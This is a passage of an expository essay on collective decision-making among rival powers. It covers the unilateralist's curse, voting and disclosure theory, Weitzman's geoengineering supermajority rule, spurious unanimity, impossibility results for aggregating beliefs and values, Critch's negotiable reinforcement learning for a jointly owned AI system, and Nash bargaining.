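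A long reflection also needs everyone to take part, so powers might hope to start one in the same way. But a power that secretly planned to send probes to distant galaxies would gain by falsely saying yes, because its rivals would wait while it launched them.

Conflicting interests cause similar trouble in committees. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) finds that members decide better by pooling independent information, but that members with conflicting preferences manipulate, obscure and exaggerate what they know. Suppose five powers agree to act if the average of their reported estimates is above zero. Four report −1. The fifth's honest estimate is +1, which would make the average −0.6, but it can raise the average to +1.2 by reporting +10.

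A yes-or-no ballot would limit the fifth power to one vote in five. Li and colleagues analyse voting as a procedure that turns continuous data into ordered ranks. This discards information but limits manipulation, which lets members with different interests share some of what they know. They also find that each member is more cautious when casting the decisive vote than when deciding alone on the same evidence.

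### Evidence that others can check

Powers can sometimes show their evidence instead of describing it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to two 1981 articles, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, which assume that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. The example in Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, is a salesman who cannot misstate facts about his product, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

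Economists call it unravelling when silence about a result comes to be taken as a sign of the worst one. Suppose power A has tested its safeguards and received a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants power B to think as well of them as possible. If A never published its scores, B would assume the average, 3. A would then gain by publishing a 4 or a 5. Once B expects that, silence means a score of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so A would also publish a 3. Silence now means 1.5 on average, so A would publish a 2 as well, and B ends up taking silence to mean a 1.

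This answers Crawford and Sobel's pessimism, since A cannot keep its evidence hidden even though its interests differ from B's. But this holds only if B knows that the evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that A never ran the test and cannot prove that it didn't. If A hides scores of 1 and 2, B should expect an average score of about 2.6 when A is silent, because silence usually means that there was no test. A therefore publishes a 3 but hides a 1 or a 2, and B never learns of the worst results.

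B also has to know which way A wants to push it, because otherwise B can't tell what A would want to hide. And A has to be able to disclose information without much harm to itself, which rival powers often can't do. A government that publishes an intelligence report may expose the informant, and one that reveals how much it stands to gain may be asked for larger concessions in later negotiations. Bostrom and colleagues add that disclosure may itself be the disputed initiative, as when the evidence would help someone build a weapon.

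Russia, for example, has recommended that states review their own autonomous weapons, without any duty to report the results. By Milgrom's reasoning, other governments should assume that unpublished results are bad. But an army would also keep good results secret, because publishing them would show its enemies what the weapon can do, so its silence is much weaker evidence of bad results than a salesman's would be.

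Conflicting interests can also help bring out evidence. If one power is eager for the initiative and another dreads it, each has a reason to publish what the other would rather hide, as opposing lawyers do in court. This works only if both have access to the facts, and it corrects only e_i. If the powers disclosed everything they knew about V, the second row of the first table would apply, and the initiative would still go ahead 37% of the time in the mixed case.

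### What a vote measures

Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem, from 1785, holds that if each member of a group is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Unilateral action depends on the highest estimate in the group, but a majority vote in effect uses the median, so one wildly optimistic member cannot sway the result.

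When values differ, the initiative wins a majority vote if the median of V + w_i + e_i is above zero. The vote still cancels out some of the errors, but the result then reflects what the median power wants. This can be a poor guide to the total of gains and losses, because a vote counts how many powers gain, not how much.

| Effect on five powers | Total | Majority | Four of five | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
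| Three gain 1, two lose 10 | −17 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Four gain 10, one loses 1 | +39 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Three gain 10, two lose 1 | +28 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Majority rule passes a proposal with a total loss of 17, and unanimity blocks one with a gain of 39. Requiring four votes gives the right result in both cases but blocks the proposal with a gain of 28. No threshold gives the right result in all three cases, because the first and third proposals have the same number of supporters. Side payments could help, since the four winners in the second case could easily compensate the loser.

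Who has a vote also matters more when values differ. Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among the agents able to take the initiative, but they see two problems. Agents who thought the initiative was a bad idea may never have developed the means to take it, so the voters would tend to favour action. And if two of three capable agents are in favour while millions of people who would feel the effects are against, a vote among the three may be morally wrong. When values differ, letting the millions vote would bring in interests that the three might otherwise ignore, whereas with shared values it would mainly add more estimates of V, some of them poorly informed.

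Bostrom and colleagues suggest that powers that cannot hold a vote should imagine one, and that each should act only if it judges that most of those able to act would vote in favour. The power has to guess what the others think would happen and, if their values differ from its own, also what they want. When values differ, a power eager to act could easily persuade itself that the others would secretly approve.

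### Why results about large elections offer little comfort

Large electorates can combine their information well even when voters want different things. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting behavior and information aggregation in elections with private information*, studied two-candidate elections where each voter has some private evidence about a fact that matters to everyone. As the electorate grows, the share of voters whose private evidence affects their vote shrinks towards zero. The rest have preferences too strong for one more piece of evidence to change their minds. The winner is still the candidate who would have won if everyone had known all the evidence, because a tiny share of a huge electorate can be enough people to tip the result correctly.

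This result is only about what an informed majority would choose. An election that combined information perfectly would still approve the initiative, even though it causes a total loss of 17.

Whether an election combines voters' information well also depends on how they would react to news. In *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Bhattacharya (2013) notes that earlier models treated voters like jurors, who all become more willing to convict when the evidence of guilt gets stronger. In politics, the same news can attract some voters to an option and repel others. He shows that elections combine information under any voting rule if a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it, whatever the news. If preferences violate this condition, there are equilibria in which the election very probably produces a different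 result from the one informed voters would choose.

In *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, Bhattacharya (2021) describes a city that votes on a tax to build a school before anyone knows which of its two districts will get it. Suppose 60% of voters live in the east. If the school would go there, most voters would gain and the tax should pass. But in one equilibrium, everyone in the east votes against the tax and almost everyone in the west votes for it, whatever their evidence suggests.

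Each voter reasons that their vote matters only in a tie. A tie is most likely when the few western voters who follow their evidence have reason to think the school is coming to them. In one equilibrium, everyone therefore votes as if the school were going to the west, and the tax fails even when the majority would have gained. In another, only the voters with the most at stake respond to evidence, and the tax also fails. Only the third equilibrium gives the result informed voters would choose.

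Bhattacharya suggests this could explain why referendums tend to favour the status quo. By 2021, Australians had approved only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and American voters had passed about 41% of 2,610 state ballot initiatives since 1904. But low approval rates are weak evidence for his model, because voters may have disliked the proposals. His reasoning would apply to an initiative that could benefit either of two blocs of powers, such as a change to the climate with uncertain regional effects.

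Votes can lose information even when voters' interests don't conflict. In *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, Barelli and colleagues (2022) show that large elections can combine voters' information only if, roughly, each piece of evidence can be assigned a fixed number of points for each option so that the best option always has the most points. Suppose cooling is worthwhile only if the climate is moderately sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which case about half the voters have evidence of high sensitivity and half have evidence of low. No such system of points would favour cooling when the evidence is evenly mixed but reject it both when nearly all the evidence points to high sensitivity and when nearly all points to low. They warn that models with too much built-in structure can make elections look more reliable than they are.

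None of these theorems covers five powers. Random differences average out in a large electorate, but one unusual member in a group of five can change the result. If offsets have a spread of 1, the median offset typically lies about 0.54 from the population average in a group of five, and about 0.04 from it in a group of 1,001. The median member's preferences are therefore much harder to predict among five powers than among voters in a large country. This matters because Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that elections generally fail to combine information fully when the distribution of preferences is itself uncertain. Five powers can also form alliances and trade votes, which anonymous voters in a large election can hardly do.

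### A supermajority rule for geoengineering

Weitzman designed a voting rule to solve the free-driver problem among a small number of countries with openly different interests. Each country has votes in an assembly in proportion to its population. Raising the level of geoengineering takes three quarters of the votes, but lowering it takes only one quarter.

These fractions follow from his assumption that a unit of excess hurts three times as much as a unit of shortfall. If the assembly made a small increase, everyone who already has enough would lose 3, and everyone who wants more would gain 1. The gains exceed the losses only if those who want more outnumber the others by more than three to one, which is also when the proposal can win three quarters of the votes. Voting therefore stops at the level with the smallest total loss. If excess and shortfall were equally harmful, the same reasoning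 would give simple majority rule.

If ten equally populous countries have ideal levels of 1 through 10 and each can act alone, the country with the highest ideal sets the level at 10. Under Weitzman's rule, eight countries would support raising the level from 2 to 3, but only seven would support raising it from 3 to 4, so it would stay at 3. If a country loses 0.75 for each unit above its ideal and 0.25 for each unit below, the total loss is 9.25 at level 3 and 33.75 at level 10.

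The rule is also hard to manipulate. The country with an ideal of 8 already votes for every increase that could pass, so it gains nothing by pretending to want 10. Pretending to want 1 would lower the level to 2, even further from its ideal. Exaggerating doesn't change where this vote stops, though it would change the result if the level were set by averaging the countries' reported ideals.

The result depends on every citizen losing at the same rate from the same departure from the ideal, which Weitzman calls a "very strong assumption." If a few low-lying or drought-prone countries would suffer ten times as much as the rest, counting votes would ignore most of what is at stake, as it does in the examples with five powers.

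His model also leaves out errors in the countries' estimates. If all the countries had the same ideal and differed only in their estimates, the median of many estimates would be close to the truth. A three-quarters rule would stop near the lower quartile, about 0.67σ too low. The best threshold therefore depends on how much of the spread in votes comes from values and how much from errors, which outsiders cannot tell from the votes.

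The minority's right to reduce the level is useful only if the level can be reduced. Countries can reduce sulfate aerosols by no longer releasing them. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two, and temperatures recovered soon afterward. The right would not help against self-replicating probes, because the minority would have no way to reduce their number once they were released.

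Weitzman admits that his proposal is probably naive and that binding international votes have very few precedents. His proposal includes an executive to penalise countries that disobey and a judiciary to settle disputes. But a country able to cool the planet alone could defy the executive too, unless the others were willing and able to punish it.

### Letting one power decide

The simplest form of deference needs no communication. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that lets only the tallest person able to take the initiative decide whether to do so. Height has nothing to do with judgment, so the tallest person is as likely to err towards caution as towards action, and the group's bias towards action disappears. In the first table, the chance of wrongful action falls from 58% to 16%, the error rate of a single power. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this rule does almost as well as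 their more complex threshold method. But the group is exposed to that one person's mistakes, and they doubt that anyone would adopt the rule.

If the powers share values and are equally well informed, it hardly matters which of them decides, but if their values differ, the choice of decision-maker largely settles the outcome. If one power has an offset of +3, the other four have none and V is −1, the first power would approve the initiative, and any of the others, if well informed, would reject it. Powers that knew this would argue about who should decide just as they had argued about the initiative. If they built an AI system to decide for everyone, they would argue instead about what it should value.

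Drawing lots would at least treat the powers equally. In the same example, the eager power would have a one in five chance of gaining 2, worth 0.4 on average, and each of the others would lose 0.2 on average. If every power could act alone, the eager one would gain 2 for certain and the others would each lose 1, so the others have good reason to accept the lottery but the eager power does not.

Deference makes sense between powers with different values when one knows much more than the other and their interests are close. In the cooling example with b = 0.05, B loses 0.016 on average if it listens to A's three grades and decides for itself. If it lets A decide, A chooses m + 0.05 and B loses only 0.0025. B still does better by deferring when b is 0.25, even though A could convey nothing by talking. B would prefer to decide in ignorance only when b is above about 0.29. The case for deference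 is weaker when each power holds part of the evidence, because whichever power decides does so without knowing what the others know.

Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs where these would prevent unilateral action. They point out that where there is no relevant international law, deferring to national laws only shifts the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, because the most permissive country then decides. Existing institutions reflect the interests of whoever designed them, and a power disadvantaged by them has no reason to treat their decisions as neutral.

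Where existing institutions fail, a group can develop a new procedure for deciding together and follow it. Bostrom and colleagues cite American microbiologists, who agreed in mid-1974 to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which splices together genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines. But the microbiologists shared a profession and had similar aims, and they had to wait less than a year.

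### Why an outvoted power would comply

A power that shares the others' values usually has a good reason to accept a vote it has lost, because the result suggests that its own estimate was wrong. But suppose V and the errors each have a variance of 1, and a power whose estimate is +3 loses by three votes to two. It would still put V at about +0.3 and think the majority was mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues ask agents in this situation to comply in action while defying in thought. The power can also show the others its evidence, and since they want the same thing, they have good reason to listen and vote again.

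If values differ, the losing power may learn nothing from the vote that would change its mind. The power with an offset of +3 already knows that the others dislike the initiative and why, so by complying it gives up a gain of 2 without correcting any mistake. Bostrom and colleagues describe deferring to a majority as a sacrifice of autonomy even in the model with shared values. When values differ, a power can also sacrifice the outcome it wanted.

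One or two refusals to comply can undo most of the benefit of a vote. If all five powers in the first table comply with a majority, the initiative goes ahead 3% of the time. If one power votes but acts whenever it favours the initiative, whatever the result, the figure rises to 17%, which is slightly worse than letting a single power decide. With two such powers, it is 29%.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a fifth nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but will proceed whatever the result. They think excluding it might be fair, since it refuses to make the sacrifice that the other four are making, and that exclusion could encourage nations to comply. But if the nations have the same values, exclusion loses the group a useful estimate. If their values differ, exclusion hardly punishes the fifth nation, which can get what it wants by acting alone.

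Refusing to comply isn't always wrong, either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might not have made history go better, since much progress came from dissidents. They reply that the unilateralist's curse may have offset excessive deference to authority in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, develops the objection with examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Tubman defied laws that protected slaveholders' interests, and she had no reason to treat those laws as a check on errors in her own judgment. A commenter on the post concludes that when agents' values differ fundamentally, it no longer follows that they act alone more often than they should.

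Powers have the best reason to agree to a vote before they know which side they will be on. In the all-values case with V = −1, a power that does not yet know its own offset expects to lose 0.46 from each initiative if any power may act alone, but only 0.005 under majority rule. Weitzman suggests that countries should ideally choose the voting threshold at a constitutional convention well before geoengineering becomes a real threat, while some might still be unsure where their interests lie. After AGI, powers might similarly accept a general rule for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

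A power can still be tempted to break an early agreement later. Once it learns that its offset is +3, it can gain 2 by acting, even though it signed before knowing its offset. It will comply if keeping its word is worth at least 2 to it, if the others can impose a penalty of at least 2 for defiance, or if they give it something worth at least 2 in return.

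## Combining different beliefs and different values in one decision

Powers that differ in both beliefs and values can all vote for something that is certain to leave them worse off as a group, because each expects to gain from it. So a unanimous vote is not enough to justify a decision, although it leaves no outvoted power that might refuse to comply.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose powers A and B are deciding whether to abandon restraint and race for distant star systems. If A's probes are faster, A takes 10 systems that B would otherwise have held. If they are not, B takes 10 of A's. Each power also loses the equivalent of 1 system by racing. A is 90% sure that its probes are faster, while B puts the chance at 10%.

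| | A's probes are faster | A's probes are not faster | Expected gain by the power's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power A | +9 | −11 | +7 |
| Power B | −11 | +9 | +7 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both vote to lift restraint, although together they will lose 2 systems whoever wins. Each expects to gain more as their forecasts move apart. If A put A's chance of winning at 60% and B put it at 40%, each would expect to gain 1 system. At 99% and 1%, each would expect to gain 8.8.

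Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such cases spurious unanimity, because people agree on what to do for reasons that contradict one another. In his example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's old way of life, which they would welcome. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not cite this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because an outside observer needs a reason to favour it and the only reasons available contradict each other.

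*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both can believe this, although at least one must be wrong. The paper concludes that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but does not conclude that the duel should not take place.

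Unanimous approval of an initiative therefore shows that each power expects to gain from it, given its own beliefs, but not that the initiative is good. Giving every power a veto doesn't solve this, since neither A nor B wants to use it. Unanimous support for restraint can also be spurious, as in the earlier example of two powers that held back for different reasons.

There is still a case for letting A and B go ahead. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle, under which shared preferences give an observer a reason to agree, from democratic sovereignty, under which people may carry out what they have unanimously decided. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a difficulty for democratic sovereignty but does not refute it. A and B could claim a similar right to gamble with their own star systems. But this defence covers only those who took part in the decision, and a race between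 great powers would affect many others.

### Why a group cannot average beliefs and values separately

The group could try to avoid the problem by acting as a single rational agent, but it might then overrule a preference that all its members share. Such an agent would average the powers' probabilities, add up their utilities and choose the option with the highest expected utility. In the example, it would put the chance that A's probes are faster at 50%, expect a loss of 2 from lifting restraint and keep restraint in place, even though both powers prefer to lift it. Several theorems show that more sophisticated kinds of averaging run into the same conflict.

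John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the conflict doesn't arise if everyone accepts the same probabilities. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This result suits roulette, where the odds are known. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) questions whether objective probabilities exist for one-off events, such as a war or financial crisis in 2060. The first race for distant star systems would also be a one-off event.

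Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider groups whose members may have different probabilities. They assume that:

- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values;
- when the members all hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the group's decisions are always Pareto optimal, so no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another.

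They prove that only a dictatorial rule for combining beliefs meets these conditions, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the proof also uses a version of the independence condition from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, a working paper published as an article in 1995, reaches a similar result for a single group with given beliefs and values, without asking for a procedure that would work for every possible group. For two members, the premises are that:

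- each member satisfies Savage's axioms, and so maximises expected utility using its own probabilities and utilities;
- the group satisfies the same axioms;
- the group respects every preference and every indifference that the members share, and if one member prefers an option while the other is indifferent, the group prefers it too;
- the members rank at least one pair of options in the same way.

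If the two members have different utility functions, their probabilities must be identical. (Utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit count as the same.) So two powers that differ in both values and beliefs cannot form a group that meets all four conditions.

The star systems example shows why. To respect shared preferences, the group must value every plan at a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities. With equal weights, a gain for A counts nine times as much as the same gain for B if A's probes are faster, because A gave that case a probability of 90% and B gave it 10%. If they are not faster, a gain for B counts nine times as much as the same gain for A. But a group with a single utility function must trade A's gains against B's at the same rate in both cases. Changing the initial weights doesn't help, because the weight on A's gains relative to B's is always 81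 times as large in the first case as in the second. The group can avoid this conflict only by giving one power no weight, which would violate the third premise.

The problem disappears if the powers have the same beliefs, as in Harsanyi's theorem. It also disappears if they have the same values, since the group can then average their probabilities and still respect every shared preference. The standard model of the unilateralist's curse assumes shared values, so pooling estimates there doesn't cause the problem.

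For larger groups, Mongin has to assume that no member's beliefs, or no member's values, are a weighted combination of the others'. Groups that don't meet this assumption may be able to combine their beliefs and values without a dictator. Weakening Savage's axioms does not help much, since Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility survives even if the group only has to prefer an option that turns out better in every possible case. A group that counts A's and B's gains equally would then have to keep restraint, because lifting it produces a net loss of 2 whichever probes are faster.

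### What a group could give up

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity requirement. The group must follow its members only when they all agree on the probabilities of the relevant events, as with a plan that depends on a fair coin toss. If all members are indifferent between two such plans, the group must be too. This condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. A group can therefore average beliefs and values separately, but it may overrule A and B when they both want to race. The condition alone doesn't exclude dictatorship, so guaranteeing every member a positive weight requires further conditions.

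Averaging probabilities can also waste evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Suppose 10% are white, and two people each privately draw a ball and replace it. An observer asks each for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew white will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would work this out too if they heard each other's answers. Powers should therefore share what they know before anyone averages their forecasts.

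When a group averages probabilities in the ordinary way, the result also depends on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose A is 90% confident that its probes are faster, B puts the chance at 10%, and both see a test result that they consider nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A moves to about 99% and B to 50%, for an average of 74%. If the group had averaged first, it would have started at 50% and moved to 90%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that, given mild conditions, the only rules that avoid such conflicts combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights, this gives 90% in either order. A group that uses such a rule still cannot respect every unanimous preference.

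In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a test for individual proposals. It requires that everyone favours the proposal, and that everyone would still favour it under some single set of probabilities. The race and the duel both fail. A would want the race only if the chance that its probes are faster were above 55%, and B only if it were below 45%, so no single probability would make both favour it.

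Now suppose the race moved only 3 systems and brought each power 1 extra system instead of costing it 1. At a shared probability of 50%, both would expect to gain 1, so the race would pass the test. But neither power believes the probability is 50%, and if A's estimate of 90% were correct, B should expect to lose 1.4. The test therefore allows some deals that one side would reject if it knew the odds, but it excludes pure bets. Gilboa and Samuelson, two of the test's inventors, argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it might be too narrow for agents who are not Bayesian, such as a government that refuses to put a single number on the chance of war.

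Bets are treated differently from other deals because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas if two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. In a second version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and regret the second, because they fear that the poor will demand more political power. Sentimentalists regret the first and welcome the second. Each side thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks that an observer still has no reason to endorse it merely because everyone does.

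This would take away the authority of almost any agreement between powers with different values. If an impatient power trades distant galaxies for resources it can use now, the two sides agree for different reasons, but neither is necessarily mistaken. Mongin's argument is strongest against an adviser who treats the agreement as proof that the trade is good for the world, but it gives the two powers little reason not to trade. A moral realist might be more sympathetic to Mongin, since moral realists think values can be wrong too.

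Welfare economists of the ex post school respect unanimity only about outcomes and judge risks using the group's own probabilities. Mongin objects that they do not explain where these probabilities should come from, which is what rival powers would argue about. He also sees merit in the criticism that no outcome is final. A power that wins ten star systems still doesn't know what it will be able to do with them, so even agreement about that outcome may depend on conflicting forecasts.

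### One AI system for two principals

These proposals all limit how far a group must respect its members' shared preferences. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps that requirement in full but drops the fixed rate at which the group trades one member's gains against another's. He imagines two nations that might build a powerful AI system together but disagree about what it should do, because they have different values and expect different consequences from the same actions. The system needs a policy, which is a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. Critch asks which policies are Pareto optimal when each nation judges them by its own beliefs.

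Let k_A and k_B be the weights that the system initially gives to the two nations. The argument has three steps:

1. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some choice of weights, it maximises k_A times A's expected utility plus k_B times B's, each calculated with that nation's own beliefs.
2. A's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations. Each term is the probability A gave to an observation multiplied by the utility A expects after it. The same is true of B.
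3. Once the system has made an observation, only the terms for that observation matter. It should therefore multiply each nation's weight by the probability that nation gave to what happened, and choose the best action under the new weights.

If the nations start with equal weights, and the system observes something to which A gave a probability of 80% and B 20%, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 80:20. A second, independent observation that favours A equally strongly changes the weights to about 94:6. If it favours B equally strongly instead, they return to 50:50. The nation that predicts better gains influence over the system's goals as well as its forecasts. Nations with the same beliefs always give the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's.

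The calculation is the same as if a hidden coin toss had decided which nation was right about both the facts and the proper goals, and the system was using its observations to infer the result. A's better forecasts are no evidence for its values, and the system favours those values only because both nations wanted a policy that would do so. Someone watching the system might wrongly conclude that it had discovered that A's values were correct.

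In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27, because its decision would not depend on the colour in the way they want.

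Alice and Bob are in effect betting on the colour, and their unanimity is spurious. An equal split would give them a total utility of 40, but the bet gives them 30 whichever colour the robot sees. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because no single probability of red would make it better than an equal split for both of them. The policy is efficient only under the unrestricted Pareto principle, which Mongin rejects, as do Gilboa and his co-authors. Someone who agrees with them could accept Critch's mathematics and still think it a poor guide to what a shared AI system should do.

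In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple system of this kind. It moved around a grid with two goals, one for each principal (a person or body on whose behalf the system acts). The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one in five would fail. In a world where moves always succeeded, the system set off towards the second principal's goal. After eight successes in a row, which the second principal had considered only about 17% likely, it turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so the weight the system gave that principal fell to zero and could never recover.

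The experiment confirms that the rule works as the theorem predicts, but only in a very small world with two possible goals. It also shows that overconfidence would be dangerous for a power that shared such a system, because the power would lose all its influence if even one event it had declared impossible happened.

### Would powers accept such a system knowingly?

Each power has a reason to sign. In the 80:20 example, A thinks there is an 80% chance that its weight will rise to 80% and a 20% chance that it will fall to 20%, so it expects a weight of 68%. B also expects 68% for itself. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope that policies like this will make shared systems more attractive, because nations that cannot agree on one may race to build their own, with less time to make them safe.

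But if the powers understood the arrangement, they would know that their expected weights add up to 136%. Each has to believe that the other is mistaken, and that the other will keep its word after discovering its mistake. Critch and Russell stipulate that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets have been settled. In the grid experiment, the researchers tracked what the losing principal expected to receive by its own beliefs. The second principal's expectations dropped sharply when the system changed direction, and the first principal's collapsed after one failed move. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

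A power might also refuse because it prefers a secure share to a chance of everything. The theorem allows for this, because such caution is part of the power's utility function. If Alice and Bob each valued half a cake at 28 instead of 20, neither would want to bet, and the robot would split the cake whatever colour it saw, even though the weights would still shift. Powers that care most about survival could therefore share a system without risking their survival on a forecast, as long as the system had accurate information about how much they valued it.

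In the public reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one reviewer doubted that people would accept the rule, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours the other side. The reviewer also doubted that the parties would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer was more hopeful, because a party that submits an inaccurate model of the world loses weight in the decision, which might discourage cheating.

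In the cake example, Alice can still gain by lying about her beliefs. Suppose she is 90% sure the cake is red but says the two colours are equally likely, while Bob answers honestly. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 50:10, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 50:90, which is close enough to equal that the robot splits the cake. She now expects 29 by her real beliefs, instead of 27. Bob expects only 18 by his, which is less than he would get from an equal split. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his result leaves open, along with the temptation for parties to exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

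### Why it matters to settle the facts first

Critch assumes that each power knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. By Aumann's theorem, the weights would then shift only between powers with different priors, and it is disputed whether rational powers can have different priors. Much of the disagreement between real powers probably comes from evidence they haven't shared. A system that shifted weight in response to that disagreement would give more weight to whichever power had better private evidence.

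If A and B pooled their evidence and agreed on the chance that A's probes are faster, they would no longer both want to race:

| Agreed chance that A's probes are faster | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected gain from the race | −5 | −1 | +3 |
| B's expected gain from the race | +3 | −1 | −5 |

If they agree that A has a 50% chance of winning, both prefer restraint and have nothing to negotiate. If they agree on 70%, A wants to race and B does not, a conflict they had missed because their forecasts were mistaken. But B could give A 4 systems in exchange for not racing, and both would be better off than if they raced. Before they agreed on the odds, each expected to gain 7 from racing, and no division of the systems could have given both of them that much.

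Powers may resist settling the facts for the same reason, because each believes it is about to win. A power with good evidence might also want something in return for sharing it. Critch suggests that Alice could accept a lower weight in exchange for information from Bob that would help her decide which policy to ask for. Such a deal can benefit both, but a power that expects to trade its evidence will not reveal it early.

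Powers do best to pool their forecasts and then strike a bargain while the outcome is still uncertain, rather than wait to see what happens. Suppose that without a deal the whole cake goes to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, and that both now think the colours equally likely. If each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20, each expects only 15 without a deal, so both would agree to an equal split. Once they see that the cake is red, Alice has no selfish reason to give any of it up. With shared forecasts, the weights in a joint AI system would stay fixed, but the powers would still have to bargain over what they should be. John Nash proposed a solution to this bargaining problem in 1950.

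## Bargaining over restraint

Powers A and B agree that the initiative has a 60% chance of success, but A expects to gain 4 from it and B expects to lose 5.6. Debating whether the initiative is good doesn't help them, since both know it is good for A and bad for B. But they can negotiate terms on which A would hold back, and such terms could suit both powers without changing either one's forecasts or values.

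A and B need something to bargain with. Suppose they can exchange star systems, and that the initiative would be as good for A as gaining 4 systems and as bad for B as losing 5.6.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes a negotiation between two parties by a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the two could reach by agreement, including agreements to draw lots. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they reach no agreement. Nash assumes that both parties are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then looks for the agreement they should expect to make, and requires that:

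- no other feasible agreement would be better for both;
- if the situation is the same for both parties, both gain the same amount;
- removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference to the one they choose;
- the units in which each party's utility is expressed make no difference either.

The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

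The proof starts by choosing units in which the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement, and otherwise a gain of 1 for each party, would have a product above 1. The feasible agreements therefore all lie within a larger, symmetrical set of agreements whose gains add up to 2 at most. If the parties could choose from that whole set, the first two conditions would give each party a gain of 1. The feasible set is smaller but still contains this agreement, so by the third condition the parties choose it there too.

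If A is free to act, the disagreement point is +4 for A and −5.6 for B. Suppose A holds back in return for t systems from B. A then gains t − 4 compared with acting, and B gains 5.6 − t. Both are better off if t is between 4 and 5.6, and the product of their gains is largest at 4.8. Each then gains 0.8, so the surplus, or total gain over the disagreement point, is 1.6.

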